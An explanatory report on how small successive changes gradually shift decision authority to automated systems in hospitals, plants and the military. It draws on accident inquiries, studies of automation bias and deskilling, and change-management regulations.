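# Review triggers for creeping automation in high-consequence institutions

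## What is creeping automation, and why can change-by-change approval miss it?

Creeping automation is a series of small changes that together delegate much more to a system than any one of them does. For example, a hospital might add a risk score, later sort its waiting list by that score, and later still cut the staff who used to check the list. A committee may examine each step and find it sound without anyone asking whether the hospital should hand over the whole decision. The stakes are greatest in high-consequence institutions, meaning those whose wrong decisions can kill people, cause a major accident or remove basic rights. These include hospitals, chemical plants, armed forces and welfare agencies.

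Industrial safety engineers have an older term, creeping change, for a similar process. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) describes it as an accumulation of small changes that often go unnoticed and that no risk assessment has covered because they happen gradually. Many of the paper's examples are physical, such as corroded gratings and temporary repairs that become permanent, but it also includes the loss of experienced staff and the slow replacement of official procedures by informal ones.

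The nearest term in data law is function creep. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, quoted in an AI Now Institute essay, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system properly does. The term fits systems that take on new jobs. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, points out that a system can also come to work quite differently while keeping its official purpose. Creeping automation may take either form. For example, a triage system can keep its purpose for years while software takes over the work of triage from nurses.

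### How authority moves without a formal transfer

Decision authority is the practical power to determine what is done, including the power to set the options, the default and the time allowed for objection. Delegation is a transfer of some decision authority from a person to a system, whether or not anyone recorded it. Both definitions include power that may not appear in a job description or a list of sign-off rights. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) observe in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that whoever controls which options appear can shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

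*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) models a decision point as a set of admissible options, the information available at the time, and a criterion for judging the result. One decision point dominates another when its outcome fixes the other's options, information or criterion. Suppose software shortlists two wards for a patient, leaving out a third that would have suited the patient better, and a nurse picks one of the two. The nurse makes the final choice, but the shortlisting dominates it because it fixed the nurse's options.

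Defaults and deadlines work in a similar way. An Illinois programme uses an algorithm to select managed-care plans for recipients of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Dedyaev reports that silence counts as consent and that the plan becomes fixed after a 90-day window for choosing. Recipients keep the right to choose, but the algorithm decides for anyone who misses the letter or does not understand it.

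Authority also moves when the people who could have decided without the software leave. A front-line official can soften a rule for one unusual case, but softening a rule built into software requires someone to redesign the system, so discretion passes from officials to designers. If the experienced officials then leave, the formal right to overrule the software remains, but hardly anyone is left who could use it well. Reliance on the software can also change while the staff and the software stay the same. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes gradual shifts, over repeated use, in how much people hand to an AI system and how often they verify its output.

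Delegation is therefore a matter of degree. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, writes it as a weight α between 0 and 1:

executed decision = α × (AI recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently. The organisation ignores the AI system at α = 0 and follows it entirely at α = 1. The formula suits decisions that can be averaged, such as the size of an investment. A patient either goes home or stays, so in a hospital α is better understood as the share of cases in which the system's output is not overridden. Dixon's organisation also sets α on purpose, whereas in creeping automation α rises without anyone having chosen a value for it.

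This weight is different from autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes autonomy as how far an agent can operate without the involvement of another, and warns against equating it with delegated authority. A crude sorting rule with almost no autonomy can have a great deal of authority if everyone works through the list in the order it produces. An institution that looks only for "autonomous" systems would miss that rule.

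### Deliberate delegation

Some delegation is intended, and some of it makes people safer. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. It requires only ordinary approval for operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on staffed bases and crewed platforms, where a crew may have no time to pick targets one by one. On a much smaller scale, *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who let AI agents write code and do much of the technical review, but kept control of what entered production and gave the agents no access to production data.

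In both cases somebody set the boundary deliberately and can say where it is. The boundary can also move. Dixon argues that an organisation should give a system more authority as the evidence for it improves and take authority back when risk grows, so governance requires repeated decisions and a single certification is not enough.

The problem is delegation that nobody assessed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the phrase "overextension of delegated authority" for permissions that users gave for one purpose but that gradually stretch to cover broader activities. It notes that failures that build up over time rarely show in any single exchange. Such failures also rarely show in any single approval.

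### An invented example: eight changes in an emergency department

The following case is invented. At the start, two triage nurses work each night in a hospital's emergency department. They see every arriving patient, judge how urgent the case is and decide where the patient should wait. Over 24 months the hospital makes eight changes.

| No. | Month | Change | Why it looks minor | What moves to the software |
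|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A tool summarises each patient's notes | The full notes are one click away | What the nurse reads first |
| 2 | 4 | The software suggests a triage score | The nurse can enter a different score | The starting point of the judgment |
| 3 | 7 | The score sorts the queue | Staff already use the score, and can move a patient by hand | The order in which doctors see patients |
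| 4 | 10 | The software pre-fills orders for tests and drugs | A doctor still signs every order | The default treatment |
| 5 | 14 | The screen hides alerts for patients with low scores | Most of these alerts were false alarms | Which warnings staff see |
| 6 | 17 | The hospital removes the second triage nurse at night | The queue moves faster now, and this is a staffing matter | Assessments that the second nurse made unaided |
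| 7 | 21 | The software reroutes low-risk patients to a walk-in clinic unless a nurse objects within five minutes | The nurse has a veto | The default destination and the time to object |
| 8 | 24 | An AI agent arranges discharge | It only handles letters, transport and follow-up bookings | The steps that send a patient home |

Honest, competent reviewers could accept every reason in the fourth column. Alarm fatigue is a real problem, and a tool that books taxis does sound like clerical help.

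Suppose a woman arrives at three in the morning in month 25 with nausea and tiredness, which can be signs of a heart attack. The summary leaves out a line about chest pain from a visit two years earlier. Her score is low, so her name goes to the bottom of the queue and the screen suppresses an alert about her pulse. The one nurse on duty is busy with another patient. After five minutes, the software reroutes her to the clinic, which opens at eight, and the agent closes the visit and books a taxi.

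The hospital's policy still gives triage to the nurse and discharge to the doctor. That is roughly what happens for patients with high scores, since a doctor soon sees them and can change anything. For patients with low scores, the software's output determines when anyone looks at them, which warnings appear and where they go. A nurse now has to decide to keep such a patient, whereas two years earlier a nurse had to decide to send her away.

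The veto in change 7 was supposed to guard against this. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who approve a system's actions need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. The night nurse can still refuse, but changes 1 and 5 reduced the information available, change 6 removed the time, and two years of accepting suggested scores may have weakened the nurse's competence. A reviewer who looked only at change 7 would see that the veto button works, but not how the other changes had weakened the nurse's ability to use it well.

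Changes 5, 6 and 7 are also more dangerous together than apart. Hidden alerts matter less while a second nurse walks through the waiting room, and a five-minute window is tolerable when someone is free to use it. Goff and colleagues warn that changes in industrial plants can interact if nobody examines their effects carefully, even when each has gone through the approval procedure. In the hospital the interaction is harder to spot because the proposals go to different people. A nursing manager handles the staffing cut, and the committee that approved the score may never hear of it.

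The scoring model may not have changed since month 4, when the hospital assessed it as a suggestion that a nurse would check. By month 24 the same score sorts the queue, silences alerts and picks the patient's destination, and no one has tested whether it is good enough for that. It may be, and waits may be shorter and nurses may make fewer mistakes than before. The hospital does not know, because each review covered a single change rather than the department as it now runs.

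### Fixed and rolling baselines

Reviewers can compare a change with a rolling baseline, which is updated after each accepted change, or with a fixed baseline, which is the system as it stood at its last full assessment. A reviewer who uses a rolling baseline sees change 7 as adding a timer and a new default to a department that already sorts patients by score. If the reviewer instead compares it with the fixed baseline, the department at month 0, the change is part of a move from two nurses who assess everyone to one nurse who may object.

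Change-by-change approval tends to use a rolling baseline without anyone choosing it, because reviewers naturally ask how a proposal differs from what is there today. Habit has the same effect. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Key lessons from incidents relating to creeping changes* (2019), a bulletin for the chemical industry, describes how people ignore minor changes or accept them "as the new norm".

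A fixed baseline helps only if the institution also looks at the total change since then. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sketches a detector that records the range of actions and resources an AI agent uses early on, then flags any high-impact activity outside that range unless the records show an approval widening the agent's authority. This would catch unrecorded delegation, but it would not flag the emergency department's eight changes if all their approvals were on file.

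### Four kinds of review trigger

A review trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges an institution to reassess a system. Triggers differ in what sets them off.

An event trigger responds to one change. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval. An event trigger works only if someone notices the event. The Process Safety Report's *Non-Initiated Change* (2025) notes that discussions of change at chemical plants usually assume that someone consciously decided to change something, yet pipes corrode and managers raise production targets little by little. Nurses who gradually stop questioning a score are a comparable case.

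An accumulation trigger responds to the total amount of change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together. It also tells them to compare the modified device with a fixed baseline, the version the FDA most recently cleared. Ten small updates then count as one large difference, at least if the manufacturer has kept track of them.

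Calendar triggers start a review after a set time, even if no one has noticed anything. Goff and colleagues recommend periodic reviews by people who do not know the installation, because those who work there may have come to accept its faults. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an annual review of Directive 3000.09. That schedule applies to the directive itself and sets no date for reviewing any particular weapon again.

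Outcome triggers respond to observed results, such as a rise in equipment failures or in patients who return within two days. Goff and colleagues suggest tracking measurements over time so that managers can act before a failure. An outcome trigger can detect drift that no change record shows. However, someone must collect the right figures, and where accidents are rare, those figures may look fine for years.

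### Three sectors with the same question

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, use a procedure called management of change (MOC) to review and authorise planned changes before making them. In the United States, makers of many medical devices rely on 510(k) clearance, which allows them to market a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed. They need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The US military uses senior review, in which top defence officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, as Directive 3000.09 requires.

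Refineries, heart monitors and missiles differ technically, but their sectors are comparable because each has to decide when a changed system is no longer the one it approved, and each has had to write a rule for deciding. The rules cover different things. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* presents MOC as covering a plant's organisation and activities as well as its equipment, so a cut in night staff could count as a change in its own right. The FDA's comparison concerns the device, which does not include the number of nurses on the ward.

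## What evidence shows that small changes can add up unnoticed?

The concern about creeping automation combines the claims that small changes accumulate into a large one, that people gradually stop checking, and that institutions fail to notice. Each claim needs its own evidence. Accident investigations provide the best evidence on accumulation and on institutions' failure to notice, because investigators can read decades of records. The evidence on checking comes mainly from recent studies of people who work with AI, which are small or cover short periods.

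### Nimrod XV230, 2006

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and touched a hot duct low in the fuselage. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and later summarised the history in a speech to the oil and gas industry. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, counted seven steps over about 30 years:

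1. From the 1960s onward, poor design and modifications left places where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees.
2. Fuel leaked repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone.
3. From the late 1990s the air force flew the aircraft harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.
4. The ageing aircraft became harder to maintain, while the ministry kept postponing its retirement.
5. Budget cuts and reorganisation distracted the people responsible for it.
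6. Contractors wrote a safety assessment that missed the fire risk.
7. The aircraft refuelled in the air.

The leaks are the clearest example of accumulation. Goff and colleagues report that they rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year, and that nobody analysed the trend. The leak rate also rose, from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000 according to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, so more flying alone does not explain the increase. Staff regarded leaks on a large old aircraft as inevitable and treated each as a one-off. Changes to the fuel system accumulated in a similar way. The RAF's Board of Inquiry concluded that the formal adoption of air-to-air refuelling had not revealed the full implications of these successive changes, and it listed this as a possible contributory factor.

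Some people noticed that the margins were shrinking. In July 1998 an airworthiness team warned of low manning, declining experience and resources that were falling while demands rose. According to the inquiry's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Over the next few years the ministry sought to cut its logistics organisation's output costs by 20%, abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and let full airworthiness audits lapse. It thereby lost the people and reviews most likely to connect the leaks with the modifications and the age of the fleet.

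The Nimrod's safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, should still have connected them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The inquiry, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", and the work became a paperwork exercise. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a duct of the same type ruptured on another Nimrod, which the inquiry counted among the missed warnings.

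The Nimrod case is strong evidence that changes accumulate and that an institution can miss their combined effect. It is also a reason to expect less from whole-system reviews, because the ministry commissioned a £400,000 assessment of the entire aircraft and the work was poor.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance and overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 contract workers and injured 180 others. All the deaths occurred in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum under the stack. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), traces how both the stack and the trailers came to be there and gives the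 dates.

The stack was a 1950s design that vented straight into the air, without a flare to burn off what came out. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco, the owner at the time, replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own standards called for something like a flare for major modifications. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. In the years before the explosion, the stack released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and neither company investigated them.

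Trailers had stood in the same area during maintenance shutdowns for 30 years, according to Goff and colleagues; the CSB says only that BP had regarded it as a suitable spot "for years". In 2002 the refinery installed utilities there for the trailers and never removed those utilities. In September 2004 BP planned a new double-width trailer for an upcoming shutdown and put it through a management-of-change review. The form included a question about whether the trailer would stand within 350 feet of a process unit. It would, so the team had to analyse the siting, but none of its members had been trained in the method, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in that November with two action items still open and without the unit superintendent's approval. In January and February 2005 BP placed nine more trailers in the same area without a change review.

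On paper, the refinery had three of the triggers that could have caught this:

| Trigger | Rule at the refinery | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Review every newly sited structure | Staff reviewed one trailer badly and skipped the other nine |
| Accumulation | Treat a cluster of trailers as one building | Nobody applied the rule, so nobody added up the occupants |
| Calendar | Repeat the siting study of the whole refinery every five years | The study took place in 2002, and the next was due in 2007 |

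The releases from the stack could have served as an outcome trigger, but BP judged safety largely by personal injury rates, which were very low.

The CSB's documents show that in the summer of 2003 BP staff exchanged emails about whether to change the siting of trailers, after risk studies had shown that explosions could reach them in some areas of refineries. Texas City listed the question as an issue, but the CSB found no sign that anyone settled it before the explosion. These documents contradict Goff and colleagues, who write that nobody had ever questioned putting workers so close to hazardous equipment. "Unnoticed" is therefore slightly the wrong word for Texas City, because individuals had noticed the problem but the institution never turned what they knew into an assessment.

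Most startups of the unit in this case had run with high liquid levels in the tower, and outdated procedures had led operators to believe that they could change or skip steps. On the day of the accident, they pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. Habit was only part of the cause. The level indicator was also wrong, a high-level alarm failed, and the operators had probably been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

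### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Unlike BP, which broke its own rules at Texas City, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, followed at least the rule on changed designs for the 737 MAX. Crashes of the aircraft in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

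Both flights involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed and later adapted it to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at low speed. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the most the software could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The panel's chairman wrote that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

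The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the two most important safety documents were not consistently updated as MCAS changed. These were the functional hazard assessment, which works out what happens if each function fails, and the system safety assessment, which examines whether the design deals with those failures. Nobody evaluated how the changes might affect the flight deck or identified the extra work they might create for the crew. The hazard assessment included the assumption that a pilot who felt heavy control forces would act immediately to relieve them, but the crews on both accident flights responded differently. The triage score in the invented emergency department also came to do more than its original assessment covered.

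The changed-product rule, section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, sets the safety standards a modified aircraft must meet. A new design must meet the latest standards, but a modified design may keep older ones where the change is not significant, where it does not affect the part in question, or where meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little safety. The manufacturer must show compliance only for what it changed and for areas the change affects. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. Boeing has updated many features to newer standards since then, but parts of the design still date from the original certification.

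The panel concluded that this process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors. For example, MCAS relied on the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had not changed the sensor system from the previous model, and none of the changes affected it, so there was no reason under the rule to review it again. But the sensor affected MCAS, and both accidents appear to have involved the two acting together. The FAA (2022) later listed MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over trim as separate safety issues.

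In principle, the rule starts from the assumption that a change affects the whole aircraft, but Boeing presented each change separately, from the bottom up. The FAA's guidance on what counts as a "substantial" change, one that requires a completely new certificate, focused on large structural alterations and did not include changes to software or crew duties. This may be the investigation's most useful finding for creeping automation, because software and crew duties are what change when a system takes over more of a decision.

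The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the information reached separate groups in fragments. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft crew manual during certification, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function. The panel recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew, until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It also wanted manufacturers to examine both the areas a change affects and the areas that affect the change, and it called for mandatory reviews of the entire aircraft. The panel worked for about five months, and its recommendations compile its members' views without requiring consensus.

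### Do people check less when they work with AI?

Accident investigators can establish that people had stopped checking something, but they can seldom determine how quickly the checking stopped or how much difference that made. Researchers who study AI users can, at least in principle, measure both.

The best-known recent result comes from a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), of four centres that had begun using AI to highlight polyps during bowel examinations. After the AI was introduced, doctors worked with or without it at random, depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared patients examined without AI in the three months before its introduction with those examined without it in the three months after, 1,443 patients in total. The share of patients in whom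 doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a loss of about a fifth among 19 experienced doctors within months. But the study is observational, so the patients in the second period may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and workloads may have changed. The study also does not show whether the doctors had lost skill or were simply paying less attention when the AI was off. Repeating the study elsewhere would settle more than further analysis of the same data. A hospital could easily miss such a decline, because its figures might look good throughout if it tracked only examinations with the AI switched on.

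A related worry is that beginners never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it measures early learning rather than skill after a year on the job. Still, a hospital or plant that relies on its staff to overrule the software needs new staff who can do so, and this experiment suggests that new staff may not learn enough by working alongside the software.

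Over-reliance means accepting AI output that one should have rejected. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the doctors with unaltered advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Training evidently did not make the doctors immune to over-reliance. The trial was small and used invented patients, and the advice had an error rate far above what a hospital would knowingly accept, so the 14 points are not an estimate of harm in practice.

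Experienced people are somewhat better at catching wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced. Requiring a senior person to approve the output therefore gives some protection, though less than the requirement implies.

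Both of these experiments measure reliance at one moment, whereas creeping automation is a change over time. The closest evidence for it is usage data from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. Those with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

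Creeping automation may happen this way, with thousands of people each adding a little to the weight α, the share of cases in which nobody overrides the system, and no one setting the total. But in the same data, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which can be a sensible way to supervise. The comparison is also between people with more and less experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions probably liked and trusted the agent from the start. Anthropic did not measure whether more mistakes got through. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change, while a hospital usually cannot undo a mistaken discharge.

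Together, these studies give moderate support to the claim that people check less, or less well, once AI does part of the work. They provide little evidence about how changes accumulate and almost none about institutions. None of them follows a hospital, plant or agency through a series of AI additions to see whether anyone tracks their combined effect. The accidents remain the main evidence on that question.

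### Are the accidents chosen with hindsight?

People study Nimrod, Texas City and the 737 MAX because they ended in disaster. Investigators who work backwards from an accident will find changes, warnings and missed reviews, but they might well find as many at organisations that never had an accident. If so, the warnings do little to explain the disasters, and a rule that required a review after every warning would produce constant reviews.

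Figures from past accidents support the objection. Goff and colleagues mention some 800 small fires on the London Underground before the King's Cross fire of 1987, which killed 31 people. No escalator fire had killed anyone until then. On the Space Shuttle, foam broke off the fuel tank in 65 of the 79 launches for which photographs exist, and one such strike destroyed *Columbia* in 2003. Foam loss was too common to show which launch would be fatal. Similarly, the CSB recounts that an independent panel found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, but only Texas City had suffered a disaster on that scale.

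Selection makes the accidents nearly useless for estimating how often accumulated change leads to harm. It does much less to weaken the claim that changes can accumulate and escape review, since a few well-documented cases are enough to show that. Several of the warnings also predate the accidents, so investigators did not invent them afterwards. The airworthiness team wrote about the Nimrod in 1998, and BP staff asked about trailers in 2003.

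The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of 193 lives, is another case with early warnings. *Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) describes how earlier ferries had bow doors that the captain could see from the bridge. A new type of door removed that view, and nobody assessed the change. Several captains asked for indicator lights, but the company ignored their requests. The *Herald* sailed with its doors open. The change affected only the captain's information; he kept full authority over the ship but could no longer tell whether it was fit to leave. Even so, early warnings only partly answer the objection, because company archives are presumably full of warnings that came to nothing.

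Sites that were not chosen because of a catastrophe provide better evidence. In *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, Goff and Holroyd (2017) tried creeping-change workshops at three operating energy sites and found overlooked problems, including a study that had stalled because the person doing it moved to another post. But one company ran all three sites, and the researchers did not test whether an ordinary review would have found the same problems.

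Another approach is to look for a similar accident at a site that had dealt with the accumulated risk. A 2018 explosion at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, killed nobody. The CSB noted that the refinery had moved contractors' trailers out in the early 2000s and had required blast-resistant ones during maintenance shutdowns from 2013. The two explosions differed in many other ways, so this comparison can only suggest that reassessing the trailers mattered.

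A fair comparison group would include organisations chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. Researchers could list every refinery that kept trailers near process units in a given year, record all later changes, note which refineries had reassessed the whole site, and then follow them. But if a refinery has a major explosion once in a thousand years of operation, 200 refineries followed for ten years would produce about two, too few to compare. The study would have to measure a more frequent outcome, such as dangerous conditions that a full reassessment uncovers.

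The same design would work for AI. Researchers could identify all the emergency departments that adopted a particular triage tool in the same year and log every later change to the software, defaults and staffing. After two years, outside reviewers would compare each department with its state at adoption, without knowing which ones had had serious incidents. If they found large, unassessed transfers of authority in most departments, creeping automation would be common, whether or not it had hurt anyone yet. If departments with incidents had no more creeping automation than the others, the case for reviewing accumulated change would be considerably weaker.

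## How do process plants catch changes, one by one and together?

At Texas City, BP sent one trailer through management of change (MOC) and placed nine others without it. With some exceptions, US law requires MOC at sites that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. The rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, text as of August 2026). Paragraph (l) covers MOC in about 200 words and leaves much of the procedure to each employer.

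### One change, step by step

Suppose a plant wants to install software that hides repeated alarms from its control room operators. The plant first has to decide whether this counts as a change. The rule covers changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect a hazardous process. Appendix C, which is nonbinding guidance, lists computer program revisions and alarm changes among the equipment changes, so the alarm software counts.

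Before installing it, the plant must address five matters:

1. the technical basis for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any modifications to operating procedures
4. the time period necessary for the change
5. the authorisation it requires

The plant must then inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose jobs the change affects before the altered part of the process starts up. It must also update its operating procedures and process safety information, the file that describes the chemicals, technology and equipment. If the modification is significant enough to alter that file, the plant also carries out a pre-startup safety review. Reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design specification, that adequate procedures are in place, that the plant has met the management of change (MOC) requirements and that everyone has finished training.

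Guidance differs on how much scrutiny a small change needs. Appendix C suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, whereas a complex one may need a hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Olsen, a process safety consultant, argues in *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications* (2022) that changes of all sizes need the same basic review process, with a screening step to decide which specialists take part. Olsen adds that one purpose of MOC is to slow things down. In the alarm example, an instrument engineer with a checklist might confirm that the software works without learning that operators used the repeated alarms to judge how fast a fault was spreading.

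The rule's main exemption is for replacement in kind, defined as one that "satisfies the design specification". Without this exemption, every new gasket would need a review. But staff can easily mistake a different part for an equivalent one. Olsen describes technicians who investigated leaks on recently replaced pressure transmitters. Staff had assumed that the new transmitters were replacements in kind because they covered the same operating range, and people thought of their job as measuring pressure. But the transmitters also had to withstand pressure, and their bodies had a different pressure rating, which no specialist had checked.

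Operators may also adjust a process within approved limits for pressure, temperature and flow without starting an MOC review. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), a non-binding bulletin for inspectors of major-hazard sites, has a similar exception for changes to instruments and control systems "within pre-defined parameters". Its definition otherwise covers any permanent or temporary change that may influence safety, including changes to IT programmes and control-room layouts. The bulletin also recommends letting any member of staff start the procedure.

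In Britain, major-hazard sites come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, treats changes to procedures, like changes to plant, as modifications that need a risk assessment.

### When the loss of a post counts as a change

Paragraph (l) of the US rule does not mention staffing levels. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memo to OSHA's regional administrators, explains how the rule can still apply to them. If a plant cuts the number of people who run a process, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing operating procedures. The procedures then have to change, and that change requires MOC. The plant must make sure the smaller crew can keep the process safe on a normal day and in an emergency.

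Fairfax applied the same reasoning to budgets. A large cut in maintenance spending may force a plant to test or replace equipment less often, which alters its maintenance procedures and so requires a review. Changes among head-office or administrative staff do not require a review if their duties are unrelated to operations or maintenance.

This reasoning applies to staffing only indirectly. Managers could remove an operator, find that the written procedures still look workable, and conclude that they have changed nothing the rule covers. The Joint Research Centre's criteria address staffing directly by counting changes in staff numbers, responsibilities and qualifications as organisational changes in their own right. Examples include retirements, outsourcing and the relocation of specialists to another site. According to the criteria, staff reductions are a change that companies often overlook.

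Either approach would have required the hospital in the invented example to ask, before removing its second night nurse, whether one nurse could still assess patients and object to the software's decisions on a busy night.

### Temporary changes that stay

The fourth matter on the US list, the time period, is there partly because temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, according to Appendix C. The appendix also warns that such changes tend to become permanent unless the plant sets and monitors a time limit.

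The Joint Research Centre's criteria set out a procedure for temporary changes. The plant sets an end date for each change, which acts as a small calendar trigger, and any extension needs a new approval. After a set number of extensions, the plant must either document the change as permanent or reverse it. If it reverses the change, someone must verify that the plant has returned to its earlier condition.

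Offshore oil and gas companies have particular difficulty with temporary measures. When a safety barrier is out of order, they may write an operational risk assessment that lets production continue with other precautions. Goff and colleagues report that these assessments can stay in force for long periods, sometimes several at once, and that their combined effect is hard to judge. Primatech's *A Hidden Risk* (2025), a consultancy's note, gives a similar example of staff bypassing an automatic shutdown while looking for a fault and then leaving the bypass in place.

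### The five-year revalidation

The US rule also requires a process hazard analysis, in which a team identifies what could go wrong in a process and whether the safeguards are good enough. The team must consider, among other things, how controls relate to each other, where buildings stand and how people might fail. A qualified team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years so that it is "consistent with the current process".

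According to AIChE (2013), the US chemical engineers' institute, a revalidation team can either redo the whole analysis or review the earlier one in the light of changes, incidents and new information. A complete redo is more likely to expose an assumption that no longer holds. A review takes less work, but its quality depends on the earlier analysis and on how well the plant has recorded what happened since.

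The rule provides a useful fixed baseline because employers must keep every analysis and revalidation for the life of the process. A team in 2026 could compare a plant with its state in the 1990s as well as with its state five years ago. The rule does not explicitly require the longer comparison, so a plant could pass six revalidations in a row, each with a modest list of changes, without anyone examining how much it had changed overall.

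The rule also sets a shorter deadline, requiring employers to certify each year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. Goff and colleagues note that managers at Texas City certified procedures that were out of date. Managers can meet such a deadline by signing, even if no one has compared the procedures with the work.

### How accumulation escapes the procedure

The five matters in paragraph (l) do not include the combined effect of a change and earlier changes. A careful reviewer could consider this under safety and health, but the wording does not require it.

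Gradual drift is even harder for the procedure to catch, because nobody submits a request for it. Primatech lists small increases in alarm settings and feed rates among the changes that escape review because each seems too minor to report.

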